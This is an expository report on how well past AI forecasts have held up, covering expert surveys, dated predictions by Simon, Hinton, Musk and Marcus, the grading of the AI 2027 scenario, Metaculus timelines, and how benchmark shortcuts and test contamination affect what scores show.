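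People with a good recent record have had similar trouble. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that its writer's mid-January forecast of METR's time horizon at 50 per cent success already looked clearly too conservative by early March. The writer had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during 2026, and later decided that this forecast had failed too, but a closer look showed that the case was more ambiguous. Forecasts of test scores and time horizons avoid that ambiguity.

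*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so the proof announced in November 2026 should settle the forecast if it stands. A 60 per cent forecast that comes true gets a Brier score of 0.16, which looks respectable but does not reflect that the proof came 14 years before the deadline. If the chance was the same every year, 60 per cent by 2040 amounts to only about 6 per cent for 2026, and a forecaster who expected progress to speed up later would have given 2026 even less.

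## Surveys of AI researchers about language milestones

Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, asking when AI would be able to do familiar tasks such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. These milestones are less precisely defined than benchmark scores, which a program computes. The respondents had published at leading conferences, so their answers are the kind of record that Steinhardt lacked when he guessed what his colleagues would have forecast in 2021.

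### Four questions from 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers for the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and 352 of them (21 per cent) responded. Each respondent saw only a few of the 32 milestones. More than ten of the 32 were about language or code, and the table shows four of those.

| Milestone | What the AI has to do | People asked | Wait for an even chance |
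|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translate about as well as a fluent bilingual with no skill at translating, for most types of text and most popular languages | 42 | 8 years (2024) |
| History essay | Write an essay for a high-school class that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 42 | 9.6 years (2026) |
| Factual questions | Find answers online to any easily searchable open-ended question, and answer better than an expert who also has the internet | 38 | 9.8 years (2026) |
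| Simple Python code | Write concise, efficient, readable code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, given only a definition of a sorted list and examples of quicksort at work | 36 | 8.2 years (2024) |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average reaches 50 per cent, so the respondents as a group thought each milestone was as likely to come after its date as before it.

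Short versions of the survey questions can mislead. According to the abstract of the 2017 paper, researchers expect AI to outperform humans at "translating languages (by 2024)". But the human in the question is a bilingual person with no training in translation, whereas Bar-Hillel had compared machines with qualified translators.

### Early for language, late for robots

*Language models surprised us*, a Planned Obsolescence blog post co-written by Kelsey Piper, compares the 2016 answers with what happened. It finds that the answers were reasonably well calibrated overall, but that language and programming advanced faster than the researchers had expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

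Respondents in 2016, for example, gave an even chance that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee within 5.6 years, by early 2022. They expected this sooner than any of the four tasks in the table. In the third survey, in late 2023, laundry folding was still among the robotics advances that researchers expected over the next ten years.

A single early or late arrival is weak evidence that a forecast was wrong. If a milestone has the same chance of arriving every year and a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 9.6 years, it has a 37 per cent chance of arriving by the end of November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. A history essay three years ahead of schedule is therefore not very surprising. The pattern across tasks is more informative, because early and late errors cancel out in an overall measure of calibration. But the language tasks, like the benchmark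 results, probably arrived early for a common reason.

The wording of the questions may also explain part of the contrast, because several of the game questions limited practice. One asked for a program that beats the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played. Another asked for one that beats novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. The essay and translation questions set no such limit, so a model could first be trained on a large part of the web. The laundry question had no limit either, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

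A separate group surveyed researchers in late 2019, after the first large language models had appeared. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents expected several near-term milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had. They gave an even chance that AI would write a bestselling novel by 2034, compared with 2049 in the earlier survey. Yet researchers who took part in both surveys pushed back their date for human-level AI from 2062 to 2076. That change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that people could be impressed by language models without expecting human-level AI any sooner.

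### The answers of 2022

The second survey took place in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and had 738 respondents. Planned Obsolescence judges these forecasts less accurate than those of 2016. By its account, the experts still expected AI to take years to write good history essays and answer open-ended factual questions well, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

The surveys' definition of "feasible" makes the miss look worse. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) quotes the 2023 version, which counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If ChatGPT could write the essay, the task had probably become feasible by late 2021, before the 2022 respondents gave future dates for it.

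That is a serious error about the state of their own field, but it is partly excusable, because outsiders had to use a laboratory's published work to judge what it could do within a year. The definition also makes scoring harder, because nobody can observe when a laboratory could first have done something.

### Who marks the essay?

The survey's example is an essay on how whaling affected the industrial revolution. If a model writes one, somebody has to decide whether it "would receive high grades", but the question doesn't specify the school, the grade or the marker. A teacher who checks references may fail an essay that cites two invented books, while a busier colleague may give it an A.

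The term "plagiarism detectors" in the question is also ambiguous. In 2016 these programs looked for copied passages, and a language model that writes new sentences usually passes that check. Some schools now also use software that tries to recognise text written by AI, so an essay might pass the first kind of check and fail the second.

A forecast's score depends most on whether the milestone requires one success or a reliable rate of success. In a hypothetical example, the best model of 2020 gets a high grade for one essay in ten, the best of late 2022 for six in ten, and the best of mid-2025 for 19 in 20. If a single good essay is enough, the milestone was reached in 2020 and the forecast of early 2026 was more than five years too late. If most essays must succeed, the forecast was about three years too late, and if nine in ten must succeed, it was a few months too late.

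Planned Obsolescence doesn't say which rule it used. It counts the essay milestone as met and adds that GPT-4 does "pretty well in college classes". That is reasonable evidence for the second rule but not for the third.

The question about factual answers, by contrast, is too strict. A system must answer "any" easily searchable question better than an expert would, so a single bad answer would be enough to fail. It must also have found its answers on the internet, which the first version of ChatGPT couldn't search. AI systems therefore didn't meet the milestone in 2022 as it was literally worded, though they probably did, or came close, in the sense most people would intend.

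A forecast about mathematics is similarly hard to score. In 2023 the researchers gave an even chance that within 27 years AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans". The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three years later. But Alpöge found it with Claude, so even if the proof stands, scoring the forecast strictly would require knowing how much he contributed.

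### Asking for a year or for a probability

In each survey, half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half estimated the chance of the event within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. If one person answered both forms consistently, the answers would lie on the same curve of probability over time.

AI researchers' forecasts depend on how the question is asked. The surveys' main question concerns high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away, while those asked for the probability after a given number of years put it 34 years away. The effect was smaller in 2016, when asking for years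 shortened the expected wait by roughly 29 per cent.

Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. If such machines arrive in 2048, the first group will have expected them about eight years too early and the second about nine years too late, even though respondents were assigned to the groups at random. Only the second group, half of the sample, would then have underestimated progress.

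Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that turning answers into a curve also requires choosing a type of curve to fit to each answer and a way of combining the curves. These choices matter most for tasks that AI can nearly do already. A respondent who gives a 95 per cent chance within ten years, and practically 100 per cent within 20, has revealed very little about the next five years. These surveys use gamma curves, and one with a median of 2.3 years fits that answer, as does another with a median of 4.7. No gamma curve can represent the belief that the task is already done, because all of them start at zero on the day of the survey.

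### Did experts put simple Python code at 2027?

People who argue that experts underestimate AI often say that in 2022 experts did not expect AI to write simple Python code until 2027, although language models were already writing such code. Planned Obsolescence dates the achievement to 2021 and gives a slightly different version of the claim, in which experts in 2016 expected the milestone "around 2026".

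The 2016 table doesn't support that version. It gives 8.2 years, which from the summer of 2016 leads to 2024. The rows for the essay and the open-ended questions lead to 2026, so somebody may have read the wrong row. In a similar slip, *Forecasting AI Progress* gives the 2016 date for a bestselling novel as 2059, but the original table has 33 years, or 2049.

Readers can also mistake a range for a median. The charts in these surveys mark the even-chance year with a dot and draw a bar from the year with a 25 per cent chance to the year with a 75 per cent chance. The bar for Python would run from late 2019 to late 2032, assuming a median of 8.2 years and the same chance every year. A reader can make the same forecast look accurate or badly wrong by choosing different dates within that bar.

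The 2027 date for the 2022 survey is unconfirmed. It is plausible, since it would mean a wait of five years, compared with the eight that respondents expected in 2016. But Grace and colleagues chart the changes between 2022 and 2023 task by task, and a reader could easily confuse the two surveys' dates. Citing 2027 as the experts' median would require the row of the 2022 table that gives it.

Even if confirmed, the 2027 date would be weaker evidence than it seems. Part of the predicted delay could come from the fitted curves, which can't begin in the past. The question is also harder than its short name suggests, because the system gets "only" a definition and some examples, and has to work out the algorithm from them. A model that has read hundreds of quicksort programs can write another one without doing that. Respondents who took "only" seriously had a reason to choose a later date.

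### The date for human-level machines

The overall forecasts are easier to compare because AI Impacts asked nearly the same question each time. The table also shows answers to a very similar question about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance, all tasks | Even chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
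| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's date for all tasks as 2059, but the date moved by a year when the researchers cleaned the data differently. The figures for 2024 come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article about the results on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts published those results only in September 2026.

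The forecast date for all tasks barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A revision that large means the news surprised the respondents. No one can score the 2060 forecast yet, so the revision doesn't show that it was wrong. Forecasts for the narrower milestones moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year earlier.

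The samples also changed. In 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, although those from the original two gave similar answers. The response rate fell from 21 per cent in 2016 to 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024, and Portfolio reports that the last survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. These people are the most likely to know about unreleased models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the opposite concern, that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. That would make the slow forecasts for language more surprising.

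The gap between tasks and occupations is still 56 years. Grace and colleagues find this surprising, because an occupation seems to be made of tasks, and they can't explain it. They suggest that thinking about particular jobs first, such as surgeon or lorry driver, may have changed people's answers. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecast date far more than the arrival of ChatGPT did, even though the two questions are nearly equivalent.

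### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

These surveys collected dated forecasts. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) instead surveyed opinions about methods and about whether models understand language. The respondents, surveyed in May and June 2022, were researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software. They split almost exactly in half on whether language models understand language, and also on whether the field's problems can be solved without building in linguistic structure.

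The survey also asked respondents to predict how their colleagues would answer. They greatly overestimated how many believed that scaling could solve real-world problems, and underestimated how many valued linguistic structure. Doubts about scaling were therefore more common than many of the doubters realised. Those doubts looked much less secure after ChatGPT was released a few months later, but someone who had judged the field by its reputation would have thought that most researchers had expected it.

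Grace and colleagues found a different misjudgement in 2023, when only 10 per cent of respondents thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outdo people at everything, even though respondents' dates varied very widely. Both results are a reason to distrust claims about what experts expected if those claims are based on conversation or reputation, including Steinhardt's impression of his colleagues and Piper's of the sceptics.

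## Sceptical predictions that held and optimistic ones that failed

The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected language programs to improve more slowly than they did, but expected laundry-folding robots too soon. Optimists have been predicting advances too soon since the 1950s, but people who list cases of sceptics being surprised by progress usually leave these errors out.

### Optimistic forecasts with dates

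On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America, which he and his colleague Allen Newell published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon made four predictions for the next ten years, which are reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). He predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. He also predicted that critics would accept a computer's music as having "considerable aesthetic value", and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

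Only the chess forecast has a precise resolution criterion, and it came true in 1997, 30 years late. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra. If that result was important enough to count, the theorem forecast took almost as long to come true; if not, it took longer. Simon also declared that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", which is a verdict about understanding rather than a forecast.

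The table sets the chess forecast beside seven later claims.

| Claim | Due | What happened | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be "the world's chess champion" | 1967 | 1997 | Games |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a man can do "within twenty years" | 1985 | Not by 1985, nor since | Use in the economy |
| Seymour Papert, 1966: summer workers will help to build "a significant part of a visual system" | End of summer 1966 | Decades of further work | Vision |
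| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: deep learning will do better than radiologists "within five years" | 2021 | Hospitals still need radiologists | Vision, use in the economy |
| Elon Musk, 2019: Tesla will have "over a million robotaxis on the road" next year | 2020 | None in 2020 | Driving, reliability |
| Mustafa Suleyman, 2023: false statements by language models "largely eliminated by 2025" | 2025 | Still a problem at the end of 2025 | Reliability |
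| Musk, 2024: AI "smarter than any one human" by about the end of next year | End of 2025 | No | General ability |
| Marc Benioff, 2025: AI agents will soon bring a "digital labor revolution" | No exact date | Not in 2025 | Use in the economy |

In the memo for his summer project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Papert asked for programs that could separate objects from their background and then name them, starting with simple shapes such as balls and bricks. This was more modest than the project's famous description as a plan to solve computer vision in one summer. Because the memo is a work plan, it shows that he underestimated the problem, but it doesn't show how confident he was.

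Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, added that it might take ten years, and advised people to stop training radiologists. Even the ten years have now passed. His forecast was about accuracy, but his advice assumed that a more accurate program would replace the doctor. Radiologists also talk to colleagues, decide which scans a patient needs and sometimes carry out procedures, so a program could beat them at reading certain scans without taking many of their jobs. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

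Optimism about self-driving cars faded within a few years. Marcus notes in a set of slides that by the end of 2022 companies had scaled back their promises and the self-driving firm Argo had closed. Musk's predicted date for superhuman AI has also moved. The date in the table is from April 2024, when he qualified it with "my guess" and "probably". *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists his date as the end of 2026.

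Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, is the only person in the table who made a forecast specifically about language models. According to Nieman Lab, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, "Bet?" The other failed forecasts are reasons to distrust confident dates for AI in general, but they don't show that anyone overestimated progress in language. Better evidence of that comes from the researchers who hoped in the 1950s for high-quality translation without human editors. They were wrong for decades, and Bar-Hillel was right to tell them they would not get it soon.

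### Seven predictions for 2024

On 10 March 2024, Gary Marcus posted seven short predictions for that year. In *Review of past predictions*, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for OpenAI's model o3. He later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka wrote an inverted version of each prediction, asked which version fitted 2024 better, and gave marks between 0 and 1.

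| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's mark |
|---|---|
| 7–10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing GPT-5) | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage over competitors) for anyone | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 |

The marks add up to 3.25 out of 7. Habryka thought someone could reasonably argue for 4, but that 5 would be a stretch.

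Marcus's prediction that 2024 would bring no massive advance was about ability. Habryka marked it false because OpenAI released o1 and announced o3 that year, and he considered such reasoning models the biggest advance since roughly the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Marcus replied that he had named GPT-5 as his yardstick when practically everybody thought it was imminent, and that it didn't come out in 2024.

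Marcus deserves some credit for that. One commenter found a prediction market that in January 2024 gave a 76 per cent chance of GPT-5 being released within the year, a forecast that earned a poor Brier score of 0.58. But Marcus's wording also covered a GPT-5 that arrived and disappointed, so he risked less than if he had predicted only that it wouldn't arrive. Another commenter noted that the result also depends on what OpenAI calls its products. If the company had sold o1 as GPT-5, the same model would have counted against him.

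Marcus himself wrote at the end of 2024 that models like o1 were good at many tasks for which developers can generate high-quality training data, but only slightly better than GPT-4 at others. By that description, models improved a lot in mathematics and programming but only a little in most other areas, so half a mark seems fairer than either man's score.

**No robust solution to hallucinations.** A hallucination is a false statement that a language model generates as if it were fact. The inverted prediction was that somebody would find a robust solution in 2024. Nobody did, and Habryka called the original prediction unambiguously correct.

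The word "robust" would have mattered if models had improved more. If a model's rate of invented facts fell from 10 per cent of answers to 1 per cent, a user who wanted casual advice might call the problem solved, but a lawyer who needed 40 correct citations would still have a one-in-three chance of getting at least one false one. Suleyman could then claim that hallucinations were "largely eliminated", and Marcus could claim that there was no robust solution.

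This prediction concerns reliability and has little bearing on language ability. GPT-4 used perfectly good English when it gave the wrong title for the Monty Python film in Farrell's test.

**Modest lasting corporate adoption** Habryka inverted this prediction to say that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in American history. He thought the second was obviously true because companies everywhere were trying to put AI into their products. Marcus replied that trying AI is not the same as adopting it, and that many firms had tested it without getting the return they expected.

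In surveys of the time by the Census Bureau and the Chamber of Commerce, use of AI among American firms grew at annual rates of 78 and 73 per cent respectively. These rates can't settle the argument between Marcus and Habryka, because a rise of 78 per cent takes a technology from 5 per cent of firms to only 9, which Habryka could call fast growth and Marcus could call modest use.

Habryka's inversion of "modest" adoption is also faulty. An exact opposite would include every level above modest, but Habryka's version skips everything between modest and record-breaking. If adoption had been brisk, both versions would have been false. The inversion of "7–10 models" has no such gap, because any other number makes the prediction false. Habryka counted more than 20 models, from over ten companies.

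"Modest lasting adoption" is also ambiguous. It may mean that adoption is small and lasts, or that only a small part of it lasts. Nobody could check the second reading at the end of 2024. Giving half a mark each to this prediction and the one about a massive advance raises the total to 4.25, still far below seven.

### Marcus on 2025 and 2026

In November 2024 Marcus predicted that language models would become a commodity, that "price wars will keep revenue low" and that profits would be elusive (quoted in Mind Matters, 2024). He was wrong about revenue, since the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025. He has done better on profits. By his account at the end of 2025, few AI companies apart from the chipmaker Nvidia were making any. A company can sell a great deal and still lose money when chips and training cost so much, so the two predictions need separate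 scores.

Despite his score of seven out of seven, he wrote in his review of 2024 that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big round of funding, let alone one that valued it at over $150 billion.

For 2025 he published 25 predictions, sorted by confidence, which makes them easier to judge than a tweet. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counts 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. They cover several subjects:

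- General ability: there would be no artificial general intelligence (AGI), and no system would solve more than four of the tasks in a bet he had made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.
- Reliability: hallucinations and mistakes in reasoning would persist, and agents would be far from reliable except perhaps in very narrow uses.
- Use in the economy: profits from models would stay modest or absent, AI would replace less than 10 per cent of the workforce, and few if any radiologists would lose their jobs to it.

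The high score is unsurprising, because nine of the 17 predictions say that something will "continue", such as copyright lawsuits, light regulation in the United States, or driverless cars limited to a modest number of cities. A forecaster who always predicted no change would also have got most of them right. Three of the 17 are also nearly the same prediction, since unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors tend to persist together. Still, predicting no change was correct when Musk and Benioff were predicting a great deal of change. Newport reports in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that agents comparable to the programming tools never appeared for other kinds of work. ChatGPT Agent once spent 14 minutes failing to select an item from a drop-down menu on a property website.

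Marcus doesn't count in his post how many of his eight less confident predictions came true, and at least one looks wrong. He thought 2025 "could well be" the year when major AI companies' valuations started to fall, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and October.

In his list for 2026, he predicts that there will be no AGI in 2026 or 2027, that household robots will be "all demo and very little product", and that work on world models and on hybrids of neural networks and explicit rules will increase. He also expects a growing political backlash. He expects people to remember 2025 as the peak of a bubble, but allows that valuations "may go up before they fall", so higher valuations in 2026 can't refute him. His last prediction is that this list will be less accurate than the one for 2025. He cannot get seven out of seven again, because if the other six predictions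 all come true, this one is false.

### AI 2027, graded by its authors

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and far surpasses human ability by the end of 2027. The scenario gives figures along the way, so its authors can compare the pace of actual progress with the pace they described. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a development it expected within 13 months takes 20.

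In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the overall pace at about 65 per cent. The parts differ widely:

| Measure | Scenario | Reality | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Programming ability |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Use in the economy |
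| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Investors' expectations |

The software score had started at 72 per cent, so it made only a fifth of the predicted gain. The measure of how much AI speeds up research was also behind the prediction, mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. Revenue was ahead of the prediction, and one of the graders wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that it had since moved further ahead.

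The overall figure depends on debatable choices. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to stop these from dominating. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75 per cent. They had also published a faulty graph of how the length of programming tasks that AI can complete would grow. Progress on that measure ran at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the underlying model, but at 66 per cent of the pace in the graph, which misled people who relied on it.

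In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Kokotajlo used 75 per cent in his own forecast. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because they had dropped some old predictions in the meantime, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly. Their least accurate prediction was about public interest in AI, as measured by one survey. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, although the scenario described this happening in mid-2026.

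Falling short of *AI 2027* is a mild failure, since three-quarters of the pace it predicted is still very fast. It also doesn't refute everyone who worked on the scenario. Lifland's own median for a superhuman programmer was 2030, and FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to the project, had expected the wait to be about three times as long as the other forecasters did. The authors moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

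*AI 2027* agreed with the sceptics about reliability. It described the agents of 2025 as impressive in theory but "in practice unreliable", and its authors judge that description broadly accurate.

### Later dates for general AI

Metaculus has asked since January 2020 when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI. In July 2023 the median forecast was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than in early 2020, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). January 2026 passed without such a system. The median had already moved to April 2027 by 31 August 2025 (Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, 2020). Metaculus' list of questions showed August 2028 on 26 July 2026, and what appears to be the newest copy of the list shows 3 September 2027.

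A median forecast can move later simply because time has passed without the event, even if progress has disappointed no one. In August 2025 the forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance of such a system by 9 January 2026, a 50 per cent chance by 19 April 2027 and a 75 per cent chance by 5 June 2030. Once 9 January had passed without one, the first 25 per cent was ruled out. The median of the remaining 75 per cent was the date by which the old forecast had given a 62.5 per cent chance (25 + 75/2). That date is around November 2028 if the chance is spread evenly between April 2027 and June 2030. Forecasters who learned only that the system had not arrived should therefore have moved their median to late 2028. Both readings from 2026 are earlier than that, which suggests that other news made forecasters more optimistic.

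The question is also not mainly about language. A single system has to hold a convincing conversation, score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, do well on a school mathematics exam, and learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play. A late date is therefore compatible with excellent language skills. On a related market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it specifically because of the game and the requirement for one unified system.

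Andrej Karpathy, whose pessimistic 2012 post underestimated what a model could learn from ordinary text and pictures, is again among the more cautious voices. In an interview of 17 October 2025, excerpted in *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), he said that the remaining problems were "tractable" but difficult, and that "it just feels like a decade to me". He based this on intuition and some 15 years of seeing how other people's predictions turned out. He was mainly concerned that agents were unreliable and lacked abilities, such as lasting learning from experience, that they would need before a company could employ them like people. His forecast can be scored around 2035, but that will require deciding what he meant by AGI.

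## When a high benchmark score is evidence of understanding

Many of the forecasts in the earlier sections were about test scores, so we can check them against the scores alone. It is harder to know what else we can infer from a score. A driving examiner who watches a learner for half an hour infers that she can also handle roads she has never driven on. Inferences of this kind usually work for people, but a language model may score well without having the ability being tested, or have the ability and score badly.

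### Why exams work for people

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why a short exam can test whether a person understands a concept. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and examiners choose questions that reveal those misunderstandings. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to expose the mistake.

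Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each text 1 if it is taken to fit the concept and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions for which any person whose interpretation matches *f*\* on all of them must match it everywhere. A keystone can test people's understanding only because they hold so few of the possible interpretations. A model might misunderstand haikus in a way that no person would, answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong about other poems. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

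Even then, a score has some predictive value. A model that gets 95 per cent of a random sample of exam questions right will get about 95 per cent of similar questions right. It is doubtful whether the score also predicts how well the model will do on other tasks.

### Shortcuts

In the late 2010s, researchers often tested language understanding with natural language inference. In this task, a program reads a premise and a hypothesis, then decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise, might be true or can't be true. In one item, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis that there are at least three people on the dock must then be true.

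A program that never sees the premises should do no better than always picking the most common answer, which was right about 35 per cent of the time. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67 per cent right on SNLI, a widely used collection, and about 53 per cent on its successor, MultiNLI.

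The clues came from the paid workers who wrote the hypotheses. To write a false sentence, they often added "no" or "nobody", or described somebody sleeping, since sleeping contradicts almost any activity. The mention of a cat was also a sign of a false sentence, probably because so many of the photographs behind SNLI showed dogs. To write a sentence that might be true, they tended to add a reason, which made it longer.

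Gururangan and colleagues then tested three programs that did read the premises. The best scored 86.5 per cent on SNLI overall, but 93.4 per cent on the items the simple classifier had got right and 72.7 per cent on the rest. They concluded that researchers had overestimated progress. That is fair, but a program that relied on exactly the classifier's clues would have scored zero on the items the classifier got wrong, so the best program must have been making considerable use of the premises.

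McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a different shortcut, answering "it follows" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples fit this rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89 per cent of the time when it applies. Their test, HANS, contains thousands of pairs on which the rule fails, such as the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor."

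Four programs, including BERT, mostly got less than 10 per cent of these pairs right, although guessing would have got 50 per cent right. A score near zero is more informative than a score of 50, because it shows that a program is consistently following a rule that gives the wrong answer. People recruited online also found HANS hard, but they scored 77 per cent on the pairs that break the rule and 75 per cent on the others, so they were not following the rule.

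These programs are obsolete, but shortcuts come from the test items, which researchers still have to write. Having a language model write the items doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could often identify the right answer to model-written items from the hypothesis alone, too.

### Test questions in the training data

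The simplest way to look for contamination is to search a model's training data for the test questions, but most companies keep that data secret. Outsiders can instead measure how readily a model reproduces the questions word for word, or write new questions of the same kind and compare its scores on the two sets.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did both for GSM8K, a popular collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems from 2021. They had people write 2,108 new problems. They discarded any on which a second person got a different answer, and dropped others so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. This left 1,205 problems, which they called GSM1k and kept off the web.

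Such a comparison is worthless if the new questions are harder, so the researchers showed people one new problem mixed with four old ones and asked them to pick out the new one. People were right 22 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models that predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

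The worst-affected models scored about 8 per cent lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Several model families, including Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's, did consistently worse on the new problems, while the leading models of early 2024 showed almost no drop. Models that were more likely to generate the GSM8K questions word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. Yet Phi-2, whose score fell by 6 per cent, still solved more than half the new problems, so it could do arithmetic even though contamination had inflated its score.

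*ConStat* (2024) turned such comparisons into a statistical test. By its estimate, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters scored about 8 points too high on HellaSwag, a test in which models choose how a text continues.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' results. The models' developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may be good enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. They prefer the second, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of contamination, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data more carefully for just one model.

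### Changed names, numbers and clauses

Researchers can also alter old questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. It reported that all 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible.

The largest drops came from adding an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On such problems, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9 to 63.0 per cent, and the worst-affected model's score fell by over 65 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models copy steps from their training data and can't do "genuine logical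 reasoning".

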